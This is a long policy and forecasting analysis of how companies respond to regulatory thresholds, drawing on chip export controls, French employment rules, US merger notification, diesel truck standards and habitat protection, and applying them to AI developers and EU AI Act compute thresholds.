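Few AI models have been trained near the thresholds, and outsiders' estimates of their compute are poor, so other industries offer better evidence of how companies respond to such rules. The closest case is the export of chips used to train AI models. Economists have also measured responses in employment, mergers, trucking and forestry.

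### Chips designed to a limit

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, began requiring a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 4,992. The second was a data link to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the A100's link speed according to Tech Monitor.

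Nvidia had to get below only one of these limits. It kept the A100's processing speed, cut the link to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result as the A800. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) reported that Nvidia confirmed the chip's existence a month after the rule came out, when Chinese computer sellers were already advertising it.

In 2023, Nvidia did the same with the faster H100, and called the version for China the H800. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* gave the link speed between H800 chips as around 300 gigabytes per second, but Nvidia declined to say exactly how the two chips differed. DeepSeek later gave the figure as 400, compared with 900 for the H100. A slower link matters most when thousands of chips train one model together. Even so, DeepSeek trained V3, a leading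 model, on 2,048 H800s.

The Bureau closed this route in October 2023. It dropped the link-speed limit, around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. One reply in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says the Bureau kept the limit, but lawyers' lists of the revised limits don't include link speed. The Bureau kept the processing score and added a limit on performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing* explains that the density limit should stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same computing power.

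The revised rule has two tiers for data-centre chips. According to Mondaq, the upper tier covers chips that score at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. The lower tier, according to Export Compliance Daily, covers chips that score from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or at least 1,600 with a density between 3.2 and 5.92. An exporter of a lower-tier chip must notify the government, which decides within 25 days whether to require a licence.

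Nvidia soon had three new chips for China. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* described them as "perfectly straddling the line" on performance and density. The table shows their scores, calculated from their rated speeds and areas.

| Chip | Processing score | Performance density | Limit it stays just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Score of 2,400 |
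| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Score of 1,600 |

All three chips avoid even the notification tier, by margins of 1% to 4%. Three products are unlikely to land so close to three different limits by chance, so their specifications alone are strong evidence that they were designed around a rule. This is rarely true of AI models.

The H20 also lost less performance than its score suggests. At 16-bit precision, its processor runs at about 15% of the H100's rated speed. Yet SemiAnalysis estimated that one of the new chips was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. Running these models depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the limits did not cover memory speed.

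Designing a chip to fit under a limit is risky if the government can change the limit. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The government started granting licences that summer.

### Orders placed before a ban

Companies that commented on the 2022 rule asked for longer notice of future rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The Bureau was defending its decision to act quickly and did not measure any stockpile. Its view that notice leads to early buying is plausible, but it gave so little notice that the 2022 rule can't be used to estimate how much early buying a longer delay would have caused.

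Chinese companies could still guess that more controls were coming. In August 2023, the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, worth $1 billion, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for delivery in 2024. The report relied on unnamed sources and linked the orders partly to fear of new restrictions. But ChatGPT's success had also increased large technology companies' demand for chips, so it is unclear how much of the $5 billion was a response to expected controls. The October rule covered the A800, so any A800s still due in 2024 would have arrived too late to avoid it.

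Nvidia's accounts allow a better check on a later surge in orders. In April 2025, The Information reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year, nearly as much as Nvidia's total sales to China in its previous financial year (about $17 billion). DeepSeek's success in January had raised demand for the chip, so ordinary demand could also explain this surge.

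Buyers seem to have stockpiled few of the chips in those orders. For the quarter in which the licence requirement began, Nvidia reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion and said the requirement had stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion. These figures are much firmer evidence than the press reports. They show that orders can greatly exceed what buyers acquire before a restriction, though not which buyers hurried.

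### French firms at 50 employees

Under French labour law, a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied tax records from 1995 to 2007, focusing on about 200,000 manufacturing firms.

The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but the French tax records contain too many firms just below 50 employees and too few from 50 to about 58. The curve then resumes its usual slope at a lower level. This lasting drop lets Garicano and colleagues separate continuing costs from one-off costs, since one-off costs alone would produce bunching and a gap but no lasting drop. They estimate that the duties cost a firm the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

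Crossing the threshold costs a firm much less than 2.3% of its wage bill. For a firm with 50 employees, 2.3% is 1.15 times one worker's wage, but the estimate also includes a one-off saving of 0.94 of a wage, which leaves a net cost of about a fifth of one worker's wage. Garicano and colleagues suggest that the saving may arise because the duties force firms to keep better records, which helps them run more efficiently.

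Firms also tended to stay just below the threshold. Of those with exactly 49 employees, 12% had the same number the next year, compared with 4% of those with 47. Tracking the same firms from year to year gives better evidence than a single year's peak, because it shows firms stopping where the rule gives them a reason to stop.

Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, offer a different explanation for the peak, which is that firms under-report their size. Employers report their own headcount in the tax records. When Askenazy and colleagues instead calculated each firm's headcount from social-security records of individual workers, which employers would find much harder to manipulate, the peak at 49 employees disappeared.

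Their comparison of the two sources suggests that many firms passed 50 employees without reporting it. The share of firms that declared fewer workers than the social-security records show rose from about 50% to 70% near the threshold. Firms that actually had 50 employees were unusually likely to under-report by exactly one, and firms with 51 by exactly two. The pattern continued among firms more than 20 employees over the threshold. Random errors are unlikely to lead so many firms of different sizes to declare the same number of employees, 49.

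Under-reporting also affected which firms had works councils. The share of firms with one jumped from about 25% to 60% when declared size reached 50, but did not jump when rebuilt size reached 50. Askenazy and colleagues explain that taxes did not generally depend on the declared headcount, so the authorities rarely checked it and firms risked little by misreporting it.

Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and doubted that it mattered much, because investment per worker and hours per worker both rise just before the threshold, as one would expect if firms were avoiding new hires. But if a firm with 53 employees declares 49, any per-worker figure based on its declared headcount will be about 8% too high. Under-reporting could therefore explain at least part of the rise in investment per worker. The later work makes the peak at 49 poor evidence of a real effect on hiring, but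 it does not rule one out, since Garicano and colleagues also report similar cost estimates from social-security data.

The French case also shows that measurement error can easily hide a response. In a simulation by Garicano and colleagues, the effect is almost impossible to see once the typical error in firm size reaches a factor of about 1.65. On the same measure, Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates of training compute have a typical error of a factor of about 2.7, so they would not show bunching by AI developers even if it were as strong as it appeared to be among French firms.

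### US mergers below the notification threshold

In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust authorities before completing it. According to *Stealth Mergers* (2024), the law exempts smaller deals on the assumption that they are unlikely to harm competition. In 2001, the threshold rose to $50 million, from $10 million according to the American Economic Association or $15 million according to Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019).

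In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), Wollmann used the increase as a natural experiment, comparing newly exempt deals with deals that still required notification. Investigations of newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. His *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) gives the main estimate as 324, apparently the number of extra mergers between competitors each year. He attributes nearly all of the rise to weaker scrutiny.

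These companies did not have to make their deals smaller, because the threshold had moved above them. The study therefore shows that companies do more of something when the authorities no longer review it in advance, which is different from threshold gaming. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, published in the *Journal of Finance*, does find bunching, with 28% to 45% more deals than expected just below the threshold between 2001 and 2019. Merging companies negotiate the price of the deal, so they can adjust it more easily than a firm can adjust its workforce.

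Truth on the Market accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but objects that Wollmann did not show they harmed anyone. Wollmann acknowledges in the paper that his data could not show harm. He later studied purchases of American dialysis clinics from 1996 to 2017 in *How to Get Away with Merger*, because clinics compete locally and even a small purchase can reduce patients' choices.

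American merger law also has a rule against avoidance. If companies structure a deal to escape notification, the authorities can ignore the structure and apply the law to the deal's substance. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) discusses a dispute over Groq, a maker of AI chips. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and agreed to hire its key employees instead of buying the company, and apparently did not notify the authorities. In March 2026, two senators suggested that Nvidia might have broken the rule.

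The senators' letter is an allegation, and companies sometimes choose a licence for commercial reasons. To apply the rule, the authorities need evidence of purpose, such as emails or drafts of a deal that the parties later changed. They can demand such documents, but researchers studying AI models usually can't.

### Trucks bought before a diesel standard

In January 2001, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced strict emission standards for heavy diesel engines, starting with the 2007 model year. Manufacturers had to add filters that made trucks more expensive, and truck operators worried that the new engines would be less reliable. Operators that bought trucks with older engines could generally keep using them for as long as the trucks lasted.

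Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, found that truck sales rose in the months before an environmental standard took effect and slumped afterwards, which is consistent with buyers bringing purchases forward.

Industry figures show that Americans bought about 284,000 of the heaviest class of truck in 2006 and about 151,000 in 2007. The standard caused only part of that fall, since freight demand also weakened as the housing market declined. To measure the standard's effect, a researcher has to estimate what sales would have been without it, and the result depends on how well that estimate accounts for the business cycle.

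Truck operators had about six years' notice, but most of the rush to buy came at the end of that period. Buying a truck years before it is needed means paying sooner and getting less use from it, so operators benefit most from buying only a few months early. AI developers with a nearly finished model face a similar choice, though they usually lose more by launching early than an operator does by buying a standard truck early.

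### Timber cut to avoid habitat protection

Landowners can also act early when no one has set a date. The red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird of the American South, nests in old living pines. Under the Endangered Species Act, a landowner whose trees house the birds may lose the right to cut those trees. A landowner can avoid this by cutting pines before they are old enough to attract woodpeckers.

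*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) tested whether landowners destroyed habitat before the Act could restrict logging, using data from 1984 to 1990 on more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina. Owners of plots closer to known woodpecker colonies were more likely to cut their timber, and cut it at a younger age. *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (Zhang, 2004) found that landowners were 25% more likely to cut if they knew or believed a colony was within a mile.

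Neither study can fully separate the law's effect from that of other differences between plots. Land near woodpeckers may have more valuable pines or easier access to sawmills. But these differences would have to explain both earlier and more frequent cutting, even after the researchers controlled for the characteristics they could measure. Owners also have a strong incentive to cut early, because they can otherwise lose most of the timber's value, and acting early protects that value for decades.

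Regulators later weakened that incentive. Under "safe harbor" agreements, which began in North Carolina in 1995, landowners agree to protect the woodpeckers they already have, and the government promises not to add restrictions if more arrive. An owner with such an agreement no longer gains by cutting trees to keep new birds away.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares these cases with AI training and release under the EU AI Act. The chip rows concern sales to China.

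| Case | Cost of crossing the line | Ease of adjusting | How well the quantity is measured | Notice | Lasting exemption for acting early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Loss of sales in a large market | High; about a month for the A800 | Very well | Almost none | No |
| Chip purchases | Loss of supply | High if the seller has stock | Well in company accounts, poorly in reports of orders | Little, but buyers expected controls | Yes, for chips already delivered |
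| French firms | Perhaps a 2.3% tax on labour | High on paper, lower in practice | Poorly in self-reported data | Long-standing rule | No |
| US mergers | Notification, delay and possible challenge | High for price and deal structure | Usually well | Long-standing rule | No, though completed deals are hard to undo |
| Truck purchases | A dearer and less familiar engine | High for a few months | Well | About six years | Yes, for the truck's life |
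| Timber cutting | Loss of most of the timber's value | High once trees are saleable | Well, from surveys of plots | No fixed date | Yes, for decades |
| AI training | About $1 million, perhaps several times more | High for a small cut, low for a large one | Within 30% by the developer, often poorly by outsiders | About 20 months after the political agreement | Not from early training alone |
| AI release | Mostly compliance work for one model | High for days or weeks | Well | About 20 months after the political agreement | Two years |

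Companies generally responded most strongly when they had a lot to lose and could adjust cheaply. Nvidia redesigned its chips within weeks, so long notice was not essential. Whether an exemption lasts matters most for rules with deadlines, because it determines whether acting early avoids a cost or only delays it. Six cases are too few to establish how much each of these features contributes. The list also probably overstates how often companies respond, because researchers are more likely to study cases where they expect a response.

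### Which cases apply to AI developers

The truck case is the best guide to release dates, but it applies better to high-risk AI systems than to general-purpose models. Recruitment software launched before 2 December 2027 may stay exempt indefinitely, much as a truck operator could keep an older engine. General-purpose models released before August 2025 got only two years to comply. If vendors of high-risk systems behave like truck buyers, launches should surge in autumn 2027 and slump the following winter.

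Like the green paradox, the timber case is most relevant to a possible future law that restricts new training but exempts existing models.

The main lesson of the French case is that self-reported numbers can be unreliable. AI providers calculate their own training compute, and they may find it easier to choose a favourable counting method than to train a smaller model. However, the European Commission can demand the records and impose large fines, whereas French firms faced little penalty for under-reporting their headcount. A developer also has far fewer models than France has firms, so an investigator could check every model near the threshold.

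The merger case suggests that if the Commission raises the 10^25 FLOP threshold, developers whose models become exempt might do fewer safety evaluations or release models they would otherwise have held back, even if they train the same models. Researchers looking only for bunching would miss this change.

Chip exports are closest to AI development in subject matter, but the incentives differ greatly. According to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*, the 2022 rule put about $400 million of Nvidia's sales at risk in a single quarter. Under the cost model used earlier for training runs, a developer facing a $400 million cost would shrink any planned run of up to about 16 times the threshold to stay below it, compared with 1.4 times at the estimated European compliance cost.

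Chip designers also have more control than model developers over the quantity that the rule measures. Nvidia can slow a link or disable part of a processor and test the result before selling it. A developer can't remove compute from a model it has already trained, so it would need to leave a much wider margin than the 1% to 4% on Nvidia's three chips.

A developer can, however, adjust to a threshold more easily than Nvidia in one respect. Chip buyers pay for processing speed, so Nvidia makes a chip less valuable when it reduces the chip's score. A developer's customers care about what the model can do and rarely know how much compute went into training it, so a developer that makes up for a smaller training run in other ways can still sell an equally good product.

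Nvidia could also make a separate chip for China, the A800, while selling its faster chips elsewhere. A developer that wanted to do the same in Europe would have to train a second model, or sell Europeans a smaller one it already had and keep the larger one off the EU market. The second option costs less, so it may be the nearest equivalent of the A800 in AI.

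## How forecasts should model the response

Forecasters have projected how many models will exceed the compute thresholds in the coming years. If developers train smaller models to avoid a threshold, those projections will be too high, but under plausible assumptions by only a few per cent of the yearly count. Developers' responses can matter much more to a forecast of whether a model will be released before a particular date.

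### Two forecasts of model counts

Kumar and Manning (2025) project that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (both 90% intervals). Using 2017 to 2023 data from Epoch AI's database of notable models, they build scenarios for how each year's new models will be distributed across levels of training compute, then count how many fall above each threshold.

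Epoch AI published its own projection in May 2025, with an interactive tool. It uses six inputs.

| Input | Median assumption |
|---|---|
| Cost of the hardware for the largest training run | Grows about threefold a year, to $200 billion in 2030 |
| Computing speed per dollar | Grows about 1.3-fold a year |
| Length of the largest run | 100 days at first, growing about 13% a year |
| Notable models released per year | Grows 18% a year, to 162 in 2030 |
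| Models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute | Grows 11% a year, to 11 in 2030 |
| Distribution of compute across models | Same shape as in 2010–2024 |

The first three inputs give the compute of each year's largest run, which grows about 4.6-fold annually. The distribution shows how far below the largest run other models tend to fall, and the tool reshapes it to fit the assumed number of models close in size to the largest. The tool then draws the year's models at random from that distribution and counts those above a chosen threshold.

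| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, and only three models a year come near the size of the largest training run. In the aggressive scenario, spending reaches about $1 trillion, and more than 50 models a year come near that size.

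The two forecasts are compatible. Epoch AI's median forecast is 80 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2028 and 235 two years later, which implies about 140 at the end of 2028, near the top of Kumar and Manning's range.

Neither forecast accounts for how developers might respond to a threshold. Epoch AI says it does not account for the effect of regulation on the number of models. Kumar and Manning's method also omits this effect, and their data end in the year when EU legislators agreed on the AI Act, so the historical pattern can hardly include a response either. Their projection is therefore a good starting point for a model that adds developers' responses.

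Epoch AI also tested its method on past data. Using data only up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 with an average error of five models across four high thresholds. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. A response would have to remove several models a year to be distinguishable from errors of that size.

### How the projections compare with later counts

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, compared with about 20 that Pistillo and Villalobos counted at the end of 2024. If the two counts are comparable, developers were adding about 26 models a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 124 by the end of 2028, in the lower part of Kumar and Manning's range. Reaching the top of the range would take about 78 new models a year.

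The pace has probably risen since, as Bertuzzi expected. But nobody has published a full count for 2026, so Kumar and Manning's forecast has not yet been properly tested.

The known number of models above 10^26 FLOP is well below Epoch AI's projection of about ten by the start of 2026. Epoch AI's published estimates put Grok 3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 above that level, and one of its two estimates for GPT-4.5 is also above it.

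Missing data could account for the whole shortfall, so a forecaster should not treat it as evidence of threshold gaming. The model table published with Epoch AI's capabilities index gives no training compute for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, all released in late 2025. If all three used more than 10^26 FLOP, the count would already be six or seven.

### A model of the annual count

Let N be the number of models a year that would exceed the threshold without the rule. Let r be the share of those models close enough to the threshold for their developers to consider a smaller run, and q the share of those developers that actually choose one. Then

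models above the threshold = N × (1 − r × q)

If 40 models would exceed the threshold, 20% of them are close enough to be brought under it, and developers do this for 30% of those, the count falls by 40 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 2.4 models, or 6%, to 37.6.

All three values are assumptions, but each has some basis. Kumar and Manning's range implies roughly 20 to 78 new models above 10^25 FLOP a year from mid-2025, and 40 is near the middle on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster should estimate N from data that predate the rule, as Kumar and Manning do. Later data may already reflect developers' responses, in which case the formula would subtract the same models twice.

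For the share within reach, Epoch AI's list gives a rough guide. Of the 21 models with a compute figure that came out after the December 2023 agreement, five were between 1 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the range in which a $1 million compliance cost would justify a smaller run. That is 24%. The share should fall as the largest runs grow. If models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between the threshold and the largest run, the share within reach would be

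r = log 1.4 / log (largest run ÷ threshold)

This gives 21% when the largest run is five times the threshold and 9% when it is fifty times, roughly Grok 4's level in 2025. More real models are small than an even spread implies, so the true share is probably higher than 9%. Still, 20% will probably be too high by 2028 unless the Commission raises the threshold.

The probability that a developer responds should depend on whether it already has a model above the threshold, because most of the company-wide costs come with the first one. Suppose 40% of the models within reach come from developers crossing for the first time. If developers respond for 60% of those models and 10% of the others, the average response rate is 30%.

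The next table changes the assumptions one or two at a time. The last row uses the ratio between Kumar and Manning's two projections, in which about 46% of the models above 10^25 FLOP are also above 10^26.

| What changes | Low case | High case | Models above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models without the rule | 20 | 78 | 19 to 73 |
| Share within reach | 10% | 40% | 38.8 to 35.2 |
| Share of those that respond | 10% | 60% | 39.2 to 35.2 |
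| Both shares together | 10% and 10% | 40% and 60% | 39.6 to 30.4 |
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 37.6 to about 18 |

The total depends far more on how many models there would be without the rule than on how developers respond to it. Kumar and Manning's upper figure of 306 is about three times their lower figure of 103, whereas a 6% response would reduce them only to 288 and 97. Even if 40% of the models were within reach of the threshold and 60% of their developers responded, the count would fall by only 24%. To estimate the total better, forecasters should therefore work on investment and chip supply before refining the estimate of threshold gaming.

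The response matters more for forecasts of how many models fall just above the threshold. In the example, that number is 8 without the rule and 5.6 with it, a drop of 30%.

### Enforcement, postponement and revision

The example assumes that the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically, and notes that the Act has no automatic formula for updating it. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the chance of a political decision to change it.

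Suppose that chance is 25% for the year in question. The weighted average of the two outcomes is about 33 models, but the count will probably be near either 38 or 18, depending on what the Commission does. Publishing both figures with their probabilities is better than publishing 33.

A postponement is probably more likely for high-risk systems, whose rules the EU has already delayed once, than for general-purpose models. Forecasters should estimate the chance of a postponement separately from whether developers expect one. Developers decide whether to hurry weeks or months before the date, so a postponement agreed in the final week can't undo a release already made.

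Enforcement affects both threshold gaming and non-compliance. If developers doubt that the Commission will act, some will train above the threshold and not notify. If they expect fines, more will notify and more will stay below the threshold. The next table shows this with invented shares.

| | Weak enforcement | Strong enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Models above the threshold without the rule | 40 | 40 |
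| Developers within reach that train a smaller model | 15% | 40% |
| Models trained above the threshold | 38.8 | 36.8 |
| Share of those kept out of the EU | 5% | 5% |
| Models above the threshold on the EU market | 36.9 | 35.0 |
| Share of those not notified | 25% | 5% |
| Models notified | 27.6 | 33.2 |

Stronger enforcement lowers the number of models trained above the threshold by two but raises the number notified by more than five. Someone who looked only at notifications might wrongly conclude that developers were training more large models. Each share in the table applies only to the models left after the previous step, so no model is subtracted twice.

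There is little evidence on what share of providers fail to notify. The AI Accountability Lab's count in August 2026 implies that 34% of the training summaries it expected were missing. But publishing a summary is a separate duty from notifying, it applies to many models below 10^25 FLOP, and some of the missing summaries may not have been due. By contrast, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice and are implementing it. But several companies that signed the code published their training summaries late, so a signature doesn't guarantee a notification. A range of 5% to 25% seems reasonable until the Commission publishes better evidence.

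The Commission's first requests for information show that it has started to use its powers, though not necessarily to punish anyone. In Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, an official promised a "constructive dialogue" with providers. A policy lead at SaferAI, a non-profit that had urged the Commission to act early, said in the same article that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The six months end in early February 2027. President Trump's threats against the EU over its fines on American technology companies may make the Commission more cautious.

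A forecaster should give separate probabilities for a request, a formal investigation and a fine. The requests of August 2026 make an investigation more likely, but they are much weaker evidence that fines will follow, because companies can answer the requests and correct their mistakes before being fined.

### Release dates

Releases need a separate calculation, because a developer that launches a few weeks early usually doesn't change the number of models released in a year. At 40 models a year, developers release about 3.3 in an average month. If they bring forward 30% of the releases they would otherwise make in the month after a deadline, about one model launches before the deadline instead of after it.

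If the deadline is 2 August, the annual count doesn't change. If it is 1 January, as in New York, the old year gains a model and the new year loses one, so the counts become 41 and 39.

One extra release can change how a forecasting question about the weeks before the deadline resolves. If releases follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3.3, the chance of at least five in the month before the deadline is 24%. With one more expected release, the chance rises to 44%.

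The effect can be larger for a single developer. Suppose a forecaster expects a model ten days after the deadline, with a standard deviation of 20 days. The chance that it comes out before the deadline is 31%. If the developer moves its whole schedule forward by two weeks, the chance becomes 58%. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer will do so should combine the two:

0.7 × 31% + 0.3 × 58% ≈ 39%

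The two weeks would hardly matter for a question about whether the same model will come out within the year, unless the year ended near the deadline.

Forecasters should also distinguish releases moved ahead of a deadline from additional ones. A moved release raises the count before the deadline and lowers it afterwards, as happened with American truck sales around the 2007 diesel standard. An additional release is one the developer would not otherwise have launched, such as an early version released only so that later upgrades could keep the older compliance date. It raises the count before the deadline without lowering it later.

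In the example, both months average 3.3 releases. Moving one release earlier changes the averages to 4.3 and 2.3, while adding one changes them to 4.3 and 3.3. The two-month total is 6.7 in the first case and 7.7 in the second. Chance alone often produces a difference of one release, so forecasters can't distinguish the two cases using data from a single deadline. Without evidence of a developer's plans, it is safer to assume that most early releases are moved ones, because an additional launch costs a company far more than a change of date.

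### Starting probabilities and weak tests

A forecaster can use other industries to choose a starting value for q, but should not average their results. Nvidia redesigned its chips because it could otherwise have lost a large market, while most developers near the European threshold would save perhaps a few million dollars by staying below it. The forecaster should give more weight to cases where crossing the line and adjusting to avoid it both cost little. The French evidence also suggests allowing for no real response, since the apparent bunching of firms at 49 employees disappeared when researchers used better records.

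A forecaster could assign a 25% probability to no response, 50% to a response by 30% of developers within reach, and 25% to a response by 60%, which gives an average of 30%. These weights are a judgement, and someone who thinks compliance is cheap might reasonably put half the probability on no response.

The next step is to update on the data by asking how likely the observed result would be under each possibility. Five models just above 10^25 FLOP came out after the December 2023 agreement, compared with the 3.7 expected from the neighbouring ranges. The middle column uses that result without adjustment. The last column is based on the assumption that only a fifth of those developers had any reason to respond, because most of the models came out long before the duties began.

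| Response | Before the test | After, taken at face value | After, allowing for the early dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 47% | 27% |
| 30% of those within reach | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 60% of those within reach | 25% | 4% | 23% |
| Average response | 30% | 17% | 29% |

The test hardly changes the expected response once the forecaster allows for the dates, whereas taking it at face value nearly halves the response. The calculation that allows for the dates is closer to the truth, though the figure of one fifth is a guess. Only compute figures for models released since August 2025 would change the estimate much.

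The release dates of summer 2025 are somewhat more informative, because the duties did depend on them. Five major models came out in the month before 2 August and five in the month after. That split has a 25% chance if developers brought no releases forward, 18% if they brought forward a quarter of their August releases, and 6% if they brought forward half.

A forecaster who had thought it equally likely that developers moved none of their releases or a quarter of them should now put 42% on a quarter. If the choice had instead been between none and half, the forecaster should now put 19% on half. The 30-day and 21-day comparisons use mostly the same releases, so it would be wrong to count them as two tests.

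### Choosing how a question resolves

A forecasting question can be resolved incorrectly if its rule for deciding the answer relies on estimated compute. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the European threshold. It labels the estimate only "likely", which means the true figure could be anywhere from about 10^24 to 10^26, so the small gap is weak evidence of threshold gaming. Its estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, labeled "speculative", with a still wider range that covers both the European and the American thresholds.

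The European count is broader than Epoch AI's, so even a perfect Epoch AI estimate could put a model on the wrong side of the legal threshold. If fine-tuning and private synthetic data added 4% to DeepSeek's total, the model would be above the threshold, but a forecast question based on Epoch AI's figure would resolve as below it.

Errors also don't cancel out across models. Suppose 20 models used between half the threshold and the threshold, and 12 used between the threshold and twice the threshold. If estimates put a quarter of each group on the wrong side, five models are wrongly counted as above the threshold and three as below it. The recorded count above the threshold is then two too high, which would hide nearly all of the 2.4-model response in the example.

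Official records would avoid some of these problems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires the Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, subject to protecting confidential information. But the list wouldn't be a count of models above 10^25 FLOP, because it could include models the Commission designated below the threshold and omit models above it whose providers had persuaded the Commission that they posed no systemic risk. A provider can also ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, so a model might later come off the list.

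Official figures also depend on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the regimes it reviews has an independent technical way to check that reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

The definition of a model can matter as much as its compute. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because the company trained R1 from V3. The AI Accountability Lab plans to treat GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol as separate models in future assessments, each needing its own training summary. The lab's count of missing summaries could therefore rise even if no developer changed what it published.

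An out-of-date source can also distort how a question resolves. Epoch AI says it generally adds major models to its database within two weeks of release, but its list of models above 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025, so a question about 2026 that relied on that list would resolve at zero.

A well-written question would therefore fix in advance:

- the source, and the date on which to read it
- which computation counts, and whether an upgrade is a new model
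- whether "release" means an announcement, general availability or availability in the EU
- what happens if the source gives no figure, or gives a range that includes the threshold

When it is uncertain whether a model is above the threshold, the question could count the model by its probability of being above it. A model that is 60% likely, on the evidence, to be above the threshold would add 0.6 to the count. Forecasters would then have less reason to guess which of several rough estimates the judge will choose.

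### Connecting the count to catastrophic risk

For a forecast of catastrophic risk, developers' responses matter mainly through their effect on the share of capable models that escape scrutiny and on the testing time developers give up to release early. The number of models above a threshold doesn't by itself measure how dangerous they are.

The first requires a measure of capability that doesn't depend on compute. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The table shows five models for which Epoch AI produced both a score and an estimate of training compute.

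| Model | Release | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Capabilities score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 143.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 |

The last three models all used less than 10^25 FLOP on these estimates, yet each scores higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which used more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly matches GPT-5 with about a seventh of the compute. The compute figures are rough, but the pattern is consistent with better algorithms and more reasoning training.

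Capable models therefore escape the presumption of systemic risk without threshold gaming, though they still trailed the leading models of their time. GPT-5.5, released the day before DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 158.6.

Suppose that ten models are as capable as the 40 that would exceed the threshold, but would have stayed under it anyway. Assume too that the models cut to fit under the threshold lose no capability, that developers keep 5% of the models still above it out of the EU, and that they fail to notify regulators of 15% of those they release there.

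| Why the model escapes the EU's systemic-risk duties | Models | Share of all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| It needed less compute anyway | 10 | 20% |
| Its developer trained a smaller model to avoid the rule | 2.4 | 5% |
| Its developer kept it out of the EU | 1.9 | 4% |
| Its developer did not notify the Commission | 5.4 | 11% |
| Total | 19.7 | 39% |

Threshold gaming accounts for only about an eighth of the models that escape. The Commission could reduce the number that escape by designating capable models below the threshold. Some of the models it doesn't designate would still face Californian duties, and many developers test their models whether or not a law requires it, so a forecaster should count only the scrutiny that a model loses.

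To turn this into risk, the forecaster also needs to estimate how much scrutiny reduces the risk from a model. If it removes a fifth of a model's chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and all 50 models are equally dangerous, the lack of scrutiny for the 2.4 models adds about 1% to the total risk. The true figure is probably lower, because models near the threshold are usually well behind the most capable ones. Failure to notify could matter more, since it can involve a model of any size.

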